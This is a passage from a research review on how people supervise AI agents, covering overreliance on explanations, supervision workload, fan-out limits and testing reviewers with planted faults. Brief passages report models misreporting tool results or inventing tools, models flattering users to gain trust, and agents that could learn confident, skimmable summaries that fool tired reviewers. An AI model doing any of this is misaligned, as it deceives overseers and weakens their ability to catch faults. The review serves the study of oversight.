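Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a language model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. They had 301 people read answers from three models and estimate the probability that each was correct. The questions were mostly academic and multiple-choice, though some groups got trivia questions. The researchers then compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

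In the table's "matched wording" remedy, the explanation opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", depending on the model's own probability.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: the model's own probability | 10.4 points | 15.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
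| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 15.0 points | 22.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Discrimination: the model's own probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-4o, people's calibration error was close to the model's, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with the older models.

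Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Across the three models, average discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. An agent's trace or closing report is often much longer than 115 words. If the effect carries over to these, an agent could gain trust just by writing more.

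Agreement may have a similar effect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on models that validate users more readily than other people would. Users trusted these models more than less flattering ones. An agent that praises the manager's plan before carrying it out would then seem more reliable for a reason unrelated to how well it does the work.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations could still be worth having if they helped people reject wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

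| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 63 seconds |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People rejected a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones only when the answers came with sources. They also took longer when they had sources, and still accepted 68 per cent of the wrong answers. People liked answers with both explanations and sources best, and rated them as better justified than answers with sources alone.

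Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source, although some said that links made an answer more credible. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be that more careful people clicked more. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

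Whether to show an explanation along with the sources depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and people behave as they did in the experiment. With the explanation, they would reject about 62 fewer correct answers but accept about 4 more wrong ones. The explanation would therefore be worth adding only if accepting a wrong answer does less harm than rejecting about 14 correct ones, which is probably true for a meeting summary but may not be for a payment. The rates would be different for an agent that is nearly always right, because Kim's participants had unusually hard questions and an unusually bad AI.

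Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would put roughly half of them there. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. With only three questions in the contradictory group, the questions themselves may explain part of the difference. But people still accepted most of the answers in that group, even though the explanations were all under 180 words and contained the evidence against them.

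Reading an explanation takes effort, and people may reasonably decide it isn't worth it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments in which people worked with a simulated AI to get out of a maze. Written turn-by-turn directions didn't reduce overreliance, because following them was about as much work as solving the maze. Explanations helped in some versions of the task, and people relied less on wrong advice when more money was at stake. The best explanation for a supervisor is therefore one that makes checking easier, such as a link to the row in the donor database where the agent found an objection.

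### Reasons written after the answer

People may also trust an explanation because they take it to be a record of how the system reached its answer. Nine of the 16 people in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study saw ChatGPT's explanations this way, at least to some extent. Three others, all of whom knew a lot about language models, strongly disagreed.

The way researchers prepared their materials supports the sceptics. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each question was correct, then did the same with a wrong answer. It argued for all 24 answers. Steyvers and colleagues had a model choose an answer, then asked it in a separate request to explain why it was sure, or why it wasn't. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 gave reasons for being sure that they had the same velocity, and also reasons for doubting it. None of these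 reasons can have produced the answer, because the model wrote them afterwards, on request.

Agents usually display their reasoning before they act, so it could influence what they do, but it can still leave out what mattered. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which efforts to improve models' reasoning made the models more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned. More visible reasoning therefore isn't a reason to check less. Supervisors can use it to find things worth checking, such as two numbers that don't agree, but they should base their trust on the results of the agent's earlier work.

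### Saying how sure the system is

Matched wording improved both calibration and discrimination in Steyvers and colleagues' study, which makes it one of the more promising remedies. However, the researchers simulated it by showing participants explanations with all three levels of certainty, then keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. They also chose the boundaries between the levels to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" covered probabilities up to 65 per cent and "sure" covered those above 75 per cent. Average discrimination across all the boundaries they tried was 0.65, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

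The wording didn't help people choose better answers. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. A supervisor is in a better position because "I am not sure" can prompt them to open the database. The experiment didn't measure whether people would wrongly reject more answers or take longer.

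In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a message such as "The AI is 60% confident in its suggestion" made no significant difference to overreliance, overall performance or people's ratings of the system, compared with an explanation alone.

The usefulness of uncertainty statements also depends on how well the model judges its own accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of recent commercial models, found that the models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average, although reasoning models give more nuanced estimates. An overconfident model will say "I am sure" about some of the errors that a supervisor most needs to catch.

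Confidence ratings for individual steps can mislead people about a long task. If an agent is correctly 95 per cent sure of each of 20 steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). Someone who reads "95% sure" twenty times would probably guess much higher. It would be more useful for the agent to state its confidence in the whole result and name the least certain step than to put a percentage beside every line.

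### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before they see or accept its answer. Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed an ingredient that an attentive person could often see in the photograph.

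Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves before they saw it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. These three forms of cognitive forcing didn't differ significantly, so the researchers combined them. The analysis included 199 people.

| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
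|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

On questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw the suggestion immediately got 8 per cent right, while people without any AI got nearly half right. Cognitive forcing closed less than half of that gap.

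Cognitive forcing also seems to have made people reject a few more good suggestions. The AI was wrong on 6 of the 24 scored questions, so the averages imply that, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with immediate suggestions and about 67 per cent with cognitive forcing. This calculation is rough and the difference could be chance, but a real difference would explain why overall performance hardly changed.

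If the same rates applied to an agent that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, cognitive forcing would prevent about one mistake in every 100 decisions and cause about five. It would therefore be a poor default for routine work, but it is worth using where the agent often fails or where one missed error does far more harm than several needless rejections.

People rated the systems with cognitive forcing as more complex (2.95 out of 5) than those that gave immediate suggestions (2.64). When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A 30-second delay on each of 200 daily prompts would also add an hour and 40 minutes to the day, and few people would use that time to think about the next command.

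The benefit was clearest for people who enjoy mentally demanding activities. Cognitive forcing reduced how often they followed wrong suggestions from 77 to 57 per cent. For everyone else, the figure fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which could be due to chance. Without cognitive forcing, people who enjoy demanding activities followed wrong suggestions more often than everyone else, so overreliance isn't simply a matter of disliking effort. They also liked cognitive forcing less than immediate suggestions.

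Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, suggest using cognitive forcing in coding agents, though they haven't yet tested whether it would help. They watched four software engineers use an agent called Cline to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers read the plan with some care, but two looked away while the agent worked, and they paid little attention to the code once the spreadsheet looked right. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, which may not matter much, but only half could adequately judge whether the code would handle unusual cases.

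Its long-term value is also unknown. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly evaluated such methods within single sessions. People could learn to type any answer that gets them past the forced step. Zhang, Tong and colleagues note in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that most experiments use long series of similar decisions, which may themselves make people complacent. A supervisor who answers prompts all day is in a similar position, but one who checks a single report each month may rely on the system less than these experiments would predict.

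### Learning from past errors

Feedback can show supervisors how well a particular agent does a particular job, which an explanation can't. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that trust in the classical planner rose once people learned that its plans were correct. Trust in the basic GPT-4o planner hardly changed, perhaps because its successes and failures cancelled out. The researchers didn't measure whether people then accepted fewer bad plans or rejected more good ones.

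After using the classical planner, people also became more inclined to trust AI planners in general, even though its success is no evidence about planners built on language models. A supervisor could make the same mistake with a single agent, by trusting its reading of donors' notes more because its arithmetic is faultless.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants repaired more silent faults after seeing which of their earlier solutions were wrong, though practice may explain the improvement. Good feedback takes work because somebody has to find out the right answer. Waiting for complaints takes less work but is misleading, since a donor may complain about an unwanted email but never notice a missing receipt. Random checks avoid this problem if the manager keeps a separate tally for each type of task.

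### Why "trust it less" is poor advice

A warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't help people identify which outputs are wrong. If they can't tell good outputs from bad ones, they can respond only by rejecting more of both. Suppose people distrust about 13 per cent of both good and bad results, as some did with the plans in *Plan-Then-Execute*, and a warning doubles that share. If an agent is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, they will catch 6 or 7 more errors and reject about 124 more good results. Many would probably start ignoring the warning after a few days.

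The result can be worse if the errors are more convincing than the right answers, because people then become more suspicious mainly of good work. Kim and colleagues' experiment comes close to this case. They chose questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Removing the explanations made people trust the answers less, as a warning might. People rejected right answers 11 points more often, but wrong answers less than 5 points more often. If the errors had been slightly more convincing, the extra distrust could have led people to reject more right answers without catching any more wrong ones.

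Adding checks has the same weakness if they are spread evenly across tasks. If a warning led the charity's manager to double the checks from 40 to 80 and spread them over all three tasks, they would find about 16 errors. Using 40 checks on the donors' notes alone would find more errors in half the time. A more useful warning would name the task: "The agent misses about half of the objections in donors' notes, but its sums are nearly always right."

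Even good advice about when to trust an agent can become outdated. Suppose an update makes the agent much better at reading notes but introduces a fault in how it handles refunds. The manager would go on checking the notes and accepting the sums, and a year of experience would make the mistake worse. This can also happen when the work changes but the model does not, for example when the charity starts to receive donations in another currency.

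The manager can prepare for updates by keeping some finished jobs of each type, with answers that somebody has checked, and having the agent repeat them in a test copy of the database. This would reveal a large change quickly, but a small sample can't show that a reliable agent has stayed reliable. If the agent gets *n* randomly chosen results right, the highest error rate that is still plausible (at the usual 95 per cent level) is:

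1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 30 correct results, the error rate could still be almost 10 per cent. It takes about 300 correct results to lower that limit to 1 per cent. The manager might accept a possible error rate of almost 10 per cent for thank-you letters, but it would be better to keep checking every name on the list of people who must not get an email.

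## The workload of supervising and its limits

To show that an agent's error rate is below 1 per cent, the charity's manager would have to check about 300 results and find no mistakes. At two minutes each, that takes ten hours. Reviewing plans, reading traces and writing corrections take more time, and the manager may lose concentration before finishing.

### Reading, switching and answering for the result

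Much of the work of supervising is reading. LeadDev's *AI coding assistants are twice as verbose as Stack Overflow* (2025) describes an analysis of 82,845 conversations between developers and ChatGPT, in which the typical reply was about 14 times as long as the prompt. Agents add commands, tool output and revised plans to the reading. Catalan and colleagues saw some engineers ask for the next step when they still had a screenful of text to read.

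Because people usually start an agent so they can do something else, they keep returning to a half-finished job and working out where it stands. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers about this for *MemoSync*. Agents dropped earlier parts of long conversations, and the developers forgot what they had agreed after a few days away. Some explained the whole project again at the start of a new session. Others kept standing instructions in a file, but as the files grew, 11 of the 12 rarely read them in full and couldn't tell which rules the agent was following.

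One system shows developers which remembered items an agent is using and lets them edit those items. In an experiment with 132 people, those who used it checked and adjusted the agent's memory far more than people with either of two ordinary memory systems. They also did better on the tasks and reported no more workload. People can therefore supervise more without feeling that they are working harder, at least if the interface saves them from guessing what the agent is using.

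Deadlines limit how much anyone can check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look at borderline marks, or at the kinds of answer that the AI tended to mark too generously. The study recorded how participants felt about these approaches, so it doesn't show which one caught the most errors.

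Supervisors are also accountable for work they didn't do. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* reports interviews with practitioners who spent extra effort verifying and justifying AI output because they were accountable for it. One participant read results line by line for this reason and said AI had not eased the mental load at all.

The person who saves time may not be the one who does the checking. Stack Overflow's *Coding agents are giving everyone decision fatigue* (2026) quotes an executive at Smartsheet, a software company, about an engineer who produced seven times as much code as anyone else on her team. Her code was good, but her six colleagues spent most of their time reviewing it. A company that measured only her output would miss this review time. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* describes the same shift of work from authors to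 reviewers.

### The NASA-TLX scale

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire people fill in after a task to rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes giving more weight to those that mattered most to the person.

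An average workload score can hide what kind of work someone did. For example, a supervisor who reads every command could get the same score as one who clicks through the prompts in irritation.

| Rating from 0 to 100 | Reads every command | Clicks through |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 10 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 70 |
| Poor performance | 20 | 40 |
| Effort | 75 | 30 |
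| Frustration | 30 | 90 |
| Average | 45 | 45 |

A low workload rating is just as ambiguous, because a supervisor who has stopped checking will also find the job easy. Workload ratings are therefore useful only alongside a measure of how many faults people catch.

People may also misjudge their own effort. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), self-reported mental effort changed differently over three tasks for students with and without AI, but changes in pupil size and heart-rate variability did not differ significantly between the groups. Either the students misjudged their effort or the physical measures were too crude to detect the difference. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) collected self-reported workload on the NASA-TLX along with brain activity, eye movements, skin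 conductance and heart data, so its data can be checked for such disagreements.

Studies also alter the questionnaire. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) added up five ratings, including stress and confidence in the answer, so its totals can't be compared with a six-part average. Participants reported less load when the assistant used test cases to help them judge its code. The researchers thought this was because participants had fewer suggestions to evaluate and could reason about concrete examples.

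### When help adds work

In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the workload of checking an assistant's code. Sixty people worked on three Python tasks, and the researchers compared each person's results under different conditions. One condition had no AI, and the other three offered the same language model through suggestions inside the code, a chat or structured prompts. Because the model didn't change, they could attribute differences between those three conditions to the interface.

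The study also measured *verification load*, the effort of checking and repairing the assistant's work, with an index that combined five signs in the recorded activity: failures, the time before the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses and switches. AI help reduced workload, saved time and made the answers more accurate overall, though each interface had drawbacks. But stress and fatigue still rose from task to task, and verification load statistically accounted for part of the rise.

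That last result is weaker evidence about causes than the comparison between interfaces. A hard problem could produce both more failures and more stress, whoever wrote the code. The index also can't distinguish a pause for careful reading from a pause in confusion, and somebody who accepts code without reading it would rarely pause. Most of the data came from a single session, and the assistants had no access to a larger project or outside tools, so they had much less freedom than a coding agent.

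*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports the opposite effect on workload. AI help made existing code more demanding to understand, regardless of the code's length or the reader's experience. People who knew Java well read more efficiently without AI, but using it added no less to their workload than to other people's. The paper attributes the added workload to readers having to both understand the code and compare the AI's account with their own understanding.

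The two studies probably disagree because they set different tasks. An AI assistant can take over writing a program and leave the person to check it, but someone whose task is to understand a program still has to do that themselves, and the AI's explanation gives them more to read. Reviewing an agent's work is closer to understanding a program, so delegation should save the most effort on tasks where the result is much easier to check than to produce. The charity's manager can compare a total with the bank statement in a minute, but they may have to reread all the notes to confirm that a list includes everyone's objections.

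### How developers ration their checking

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, nearly all of them several times a week. They grouped the developers' supervision into four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked |
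| Planning with the agent | Drafted plans, split up jobs and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Monitoring the run | Glanced at logs and noticed unusually long runs | Agents often failed to get back on track after a correction |
| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changed code and ran tests | There was a lot of unfamiliar code, and each fix meant another review |

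Developers rarely monitored an agent while it ran. They had usually divided the work into pieces small enough that they could wait for each result, and the small size also made the results easier to review. But planning and dividing the work takes effort, and some developers weren't sure when that effort outweighed the benefit of using an agent.

Reviewing took longer because the developers hadn't written the code themselves. One had to spend quite a while understanding the code before changing something as small as a font size. Repairs added to the work, because a developer who asks for one correction can't assume that the agent changed nothing else, and so reads everything again. If a full review takes 15 minutes and the agent needs three attempts, the developer spends 45 minutes reviewing. Showing exactly what changed since the last review would shorten the second and third readings, but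 the developer would still need to consider how the changes affect the rest of the program.

The developers coped by judging the work from the plan, taking passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimming, and trusting the agent when they didn't know the subject. Other experiments suggest that each of these shortcuts can fail. For example, about a third of the sound plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* still led to a wrong result, and the supplied tests caught none of the silent faults in *Looks Fine to Me*.

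Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably the most dangerous shortcut, because that is where people are least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but the agents may share a misconception, or the prompt may have been incomplete.

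Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. This is reasonable for the developer who let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would depend on. Another developer approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on him to know what it did. The interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through, and 12 of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The participants were experienced, had generous access to tools and gave their agents fairly small jobs, so people with less experience or longer jobs may find supervision harder.

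*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed people at two points in time, also found that they were moving from doing to supervising. Its figures showed a change in the balance between creating and verifying, but no increase in code reviewing. People may therefore feel that their job has become mostly checking even if they check no more than before.

### Fatigue from overseeing AI

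The most widely reported figures on fatigue come from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 workers at large US companies. Among those who used AI, 14 per cent said they had experienced "brain fry", defined as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity.

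According to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, people whose work required a lot of AI oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. Those with brain fry, a form of cognitive strain, reported 39 per cent more major errors, and 34 per cent of them intended to quit, compared with 25 per cent of the others. People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15 per cent lower burnout scores, but burnout is emotional exhaustion, so AI can reduce burnout and still cause brain fry.

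All these figures are self-reported. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) quotes the question as whether people had *ever* had this kind of fatigue, so one bad afternoon would count. The question also named AI as the cause, so people had to judge for themselves whether AI, a deadline or poor sleep had tired them. They also reported their own errors, and exhausted people may remember more of them. Jobs with a lot of AI oversight may also be more demanding in other ways. The survey is reasonable evidence that some people find oversight tiring, but it can't show how much of their fatigue the oversight causes.

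In another study based on self-reports, *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants described strain from the volume of AI output and from checking it repeatedly. Neither study measured whether tired people miss more of an agent's faults. Testers in the planted-command study did catch fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but that study didn't measure fatigue.

### How many agents one person can handle

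In robotics research, *fan-out* is the number of systems that one person can operate at once. The basic calculation requires two measurements. *Neglect time* is how long a system can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how much attention it then needs before it can carry on. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy.

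Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. While it works, the supervisor can give 5 minutes to each of four others, which makes five agents in all:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5

This assumes that the supervisor moves from one agent to the next without any delay. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that predictions for drones have to include the time a vehicle spends waiting for its operator, since a long wait could lead to a failure. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in slides explaining that paper, list three sources of waiting: the operator works out and carries out a solution, the vehicle queues while the operator deals with another one, or the operator takes time to respond to a new situation. The first is already part of interaction time, and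 the other two lengthen it:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 3 minutes of waiting, the result is 20 ÷ 8 + 1, or 3.5, which rounds down to a limit of three agents.

The formula counts a minute of waiting as a minute of attention. This is right if the supervisor spends the 3 minutes rereading the trace to remember what the agent was doing. If the agent is queueing while the supervisor works with another agent, the wait uses none of the supervisor's attention, but the waiting agent gets nothing done.

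In simulations of several identical drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that accounting for waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. The number still fell by 36 per cent when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions. If an operator were expected to supervise five drones, a 36 per cent reduction would leave about three, and a 67 per cent reduction fewer than two.

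An unattended drone may run out of fuel, but a language agent at a checkpoint can usually wait until the supervisor is free. The greater danger is that a supervisor who sees four agents waiting will hurry to clear them. By the formula, this would be an improvement, as these variations on the example show.

| Change to the example | Fan-out |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| The supervisor needs 3 minutes to recover the context | 3.5 |
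| A proper review takes 10 minutes instead of 5 | 3 |
| The supervisor skims for 1 minute | 21 |
| The agent does 5-minute jobs that take 2 minutes to review | 3.5 |

Fan-out is therefore an upper limit on how many agents a person can review well, because it takes the interaction time as given, whether or not that time is enough to find a fault. A supervisor can reach 21 agents by hardly reading anything. The last row also shows that dividing work into small jobs, as Dhanorkar's developers did, increases the total review time. Four 5-minute jobs need 8 minutes of review, compared with 5 minutes for one 20-minute job, although each review may be easier.

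A supervisor working at the limit would also have no time for breaks, random checks or any work of their own. Agents don't finish at regular intervals either. In a standard queueing model where both times are exponentially distributed, with averages of 20 and 5 minutes, a supervisor with five agents is busy about 80 per cent of the time, yet each agent waits about 6 minutes on average for attention. With three agents, the average wait is just over 2 minutes, and nearly half of the supervisor's time is free.

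Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is spent reading and thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how long a robot stayed active and how many robots a person could operate, then used these to calculate the effort each interaction must have taken. A company could do the same with agents, but it would also have to plant some faults to see whether supervisors catch them, or it might mistake skimming for efficiency.

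No controlled experiment seems to have measured how workload and missed faults change as one person supervises more agents through language. In the aquarium study, people ran several tasks at once and 10 of 12 attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer, but no one did that task alone for comparison. In BCG's survey, people felt most productive with three AI tools and less productive with more than four. These figures are close to the 3.5 in the example only by coincidence, because the survey measured perceived productivity with AI tools of all kinds.

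Workplace observations suggest that people are adding agents anyway. LeadDev reports that researchers saw engineers run several agents in parallel and take on postponed tasks because an agent could do them in the background. The engineers also had to help non-technical colleagues who had started writing code with AI. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a Berkeley study of one US technology company, where employees took on more tasks, worked longer hours and sent prompts during lunch. If supervisors use all their spare time to run more agents, they may finish more jobs partly because they spend less time reviewing each one.

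### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge's argument about skill implies that people could become less able to supervise over time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers repaired far more of the silent faults than beginners did. If advanced programmers lost some of their skill through years of supervising, they would catch fewer faults in the same amount of time.

Some of the evidence concerns people who are still learning. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* reports, in its full title, higher performance, lower retention and less sense of ownership. *Cognitive Load. The Hidden Cost of Moving Fast with AI*, from the newsletter flowlabs, gives a second-hand account of another study, in which developers who handed everything to the AI scored as low as 24 per cent on a test, while those who questioned its output closely scored 86 per cent, more than the group without AI.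 If the developers chose how to use the AI, those who questioned it may also have been more capable or interested.

A student who lets an agent write every loop may never develop the skill to spot a bad one, whereas an experienced programmer, who already has it, mainly risks getting slower and less sure. The simulator studies found no lasting harm from ten-minute spells of automation, but they provide little evidence about the effects of a year's use. None of these studies followed working supervisors for long enough to show whether they catch fewer faults as they practise less themselves.

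Supervisors can also lose their understanding of a particular piece of work while keeping their general skills. A developer may still write excellent Python but have no idea how last month's program works, because an agent wrote it. Doing part of each job by hand would help with both problems. The charity's manager, for example, could prepare 20 receipts a year from the donors' records without the agent. This would also show whether the staff have changed where they record objections to email.

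### Designing the job

In the workshops on marking student tests, each group met twice, for two hours each time. After checking the AI's marks, the participants discussed what they had needed and designed an interface on paper. They wanted to understand their responsibilities, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and talk to other people doing the same work. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with SMART, an existing theory of good work that emphasises stimulation, mastery, autonomy, relationships and tolerable demands.

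The workshops produced a list of 12 design considerations but didn't test them. The list is worth taking seriously because a bored or powerless supervisor may stop trying. The researchers cite an argument that effective oversight requires a supervisor who has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in a fit state to work and has the right motivation. A better display can supply some of that knowledge, but not the authority a junior employee would need to stop a profitable system.

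The evidence for particular changes to the job is uneven, and much of it comes from older automation.

| Change | Example at the charity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The manager may refuse a whole batch of receipts without asking anyone | Proposed, but untested as a way to catch more faults |
| More time | The receipts go out only after an hour set aside for checking | Indirect: programmers who repaired silent faults took longer, but the repairs took part of that time |
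| Training | The manager practises on old jobs with known faults | Mixed: training about automation bias reduced one kind of error in a flight simulator and not the other |
| Breaks | Nobody reads traces for more than half an hour at a stretch | Tested in Mackworth's watching tasks, but not with agents |
| Rotation | Two people take turns checking the agent and preparing receipts by hand | Untested with language agents |
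| A daily limit | Nobody supervises agents all day | Untested |

The programmer Steve Yegge recommends working with agents for no more than four or five hours a day, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. BCG's researchers recommend limiting how many agents people use at once. Both limits are plausible, but neither comes from an experiment that measured how many faults people missed.

More time for review helps only if the amount of work doesn't grow to fill it. An organisation can prevent this by using the hours it has for review to decide how much work the agent does. If the charity's manager has five hours a week and a proper review takes half an hour, the manager can review ten jobs a week. If the charity wants 30, it has to find another reviewer, make the jobs easier to check, or choose 20 to leave unreviewed because mistakes in them would do little harm. If it does none of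 these, the manager will probably end up spending ten minutes on each job.

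## Testing whether the supervision works

The charity's treasurer asks the manager whether anyone would notice if the agent emailed the wrong people. The manager replies that they approved 196 of last month's 200 results, spent about two minutes on each and felt confident about all of them. The records could look the same whether the manager had missed no faults or 30, so they don't answer the treasurer's question.

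To find out, the treasurer has to give the manager some results known to be faulty and some known to be sound, then count how many of each the manager rejects.

### What the records show

An approval rate depends on both how often the agent is wrong and how well the supervisor checks. Review time is a little more informative, but it can include time when the window is open and the supervisor is away. Activity is also a poor guide. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who repaired a silent fault did not differ from those who missed it in typing speed, amount deleted or distance the cursor moved. In the preliminary interviews, one person said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

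Evidence of failure barely lowers people's confidence. After people in the main study saw which of their first three programs were wrong, their average confidence on tasks with a silent fault fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

Mitchell and colleagues propose checking such records for warning signs over time. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. A supervisor may also disagree with the agent less and less as a session goes on. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest recording whether supervisors ask for more information when the stakes rise, because a supervisor who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing.

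Each pattern can have an innocent explanation. A practised supervisor reads faster, and people should object less to an agent that has improved. The patterns are therefore better for deciding when to run a test than for judging anyone. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data in performance reviews. The monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. If the charity required two minutes per result, the manager could keep each result open for two minutes without reading it.

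Careless approvals can also affect the agent if a developer trains it on them as if they were evidence of good work. It may learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor tires, but they haven't tested this proposal.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose the treasurer mixes 20 faulty results with 80 sound ones. The manager rejects 10 of the faulty results and 8 of the sound ones, a detection rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for the missed faults: the manager may find it hard to tell faulty results from sound ones, or may be reluctant to reject anything.

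The theory assumes that each result looks suspicious to some degree, and that the manager rejects any result whose suspiciousness exceeds some threshold. Faulty results look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The *criterion* is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages. A positive criterion means the manager is reluctant to reject results, and a negative one means they reject them readily.

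The calculation uses *z*, which converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0 and a rate of 10 per cent becomes −1.28. (In a spreadsheet, the function is NORM.S.INV.)

sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28

criterion = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0 − 1.28) = 0.64

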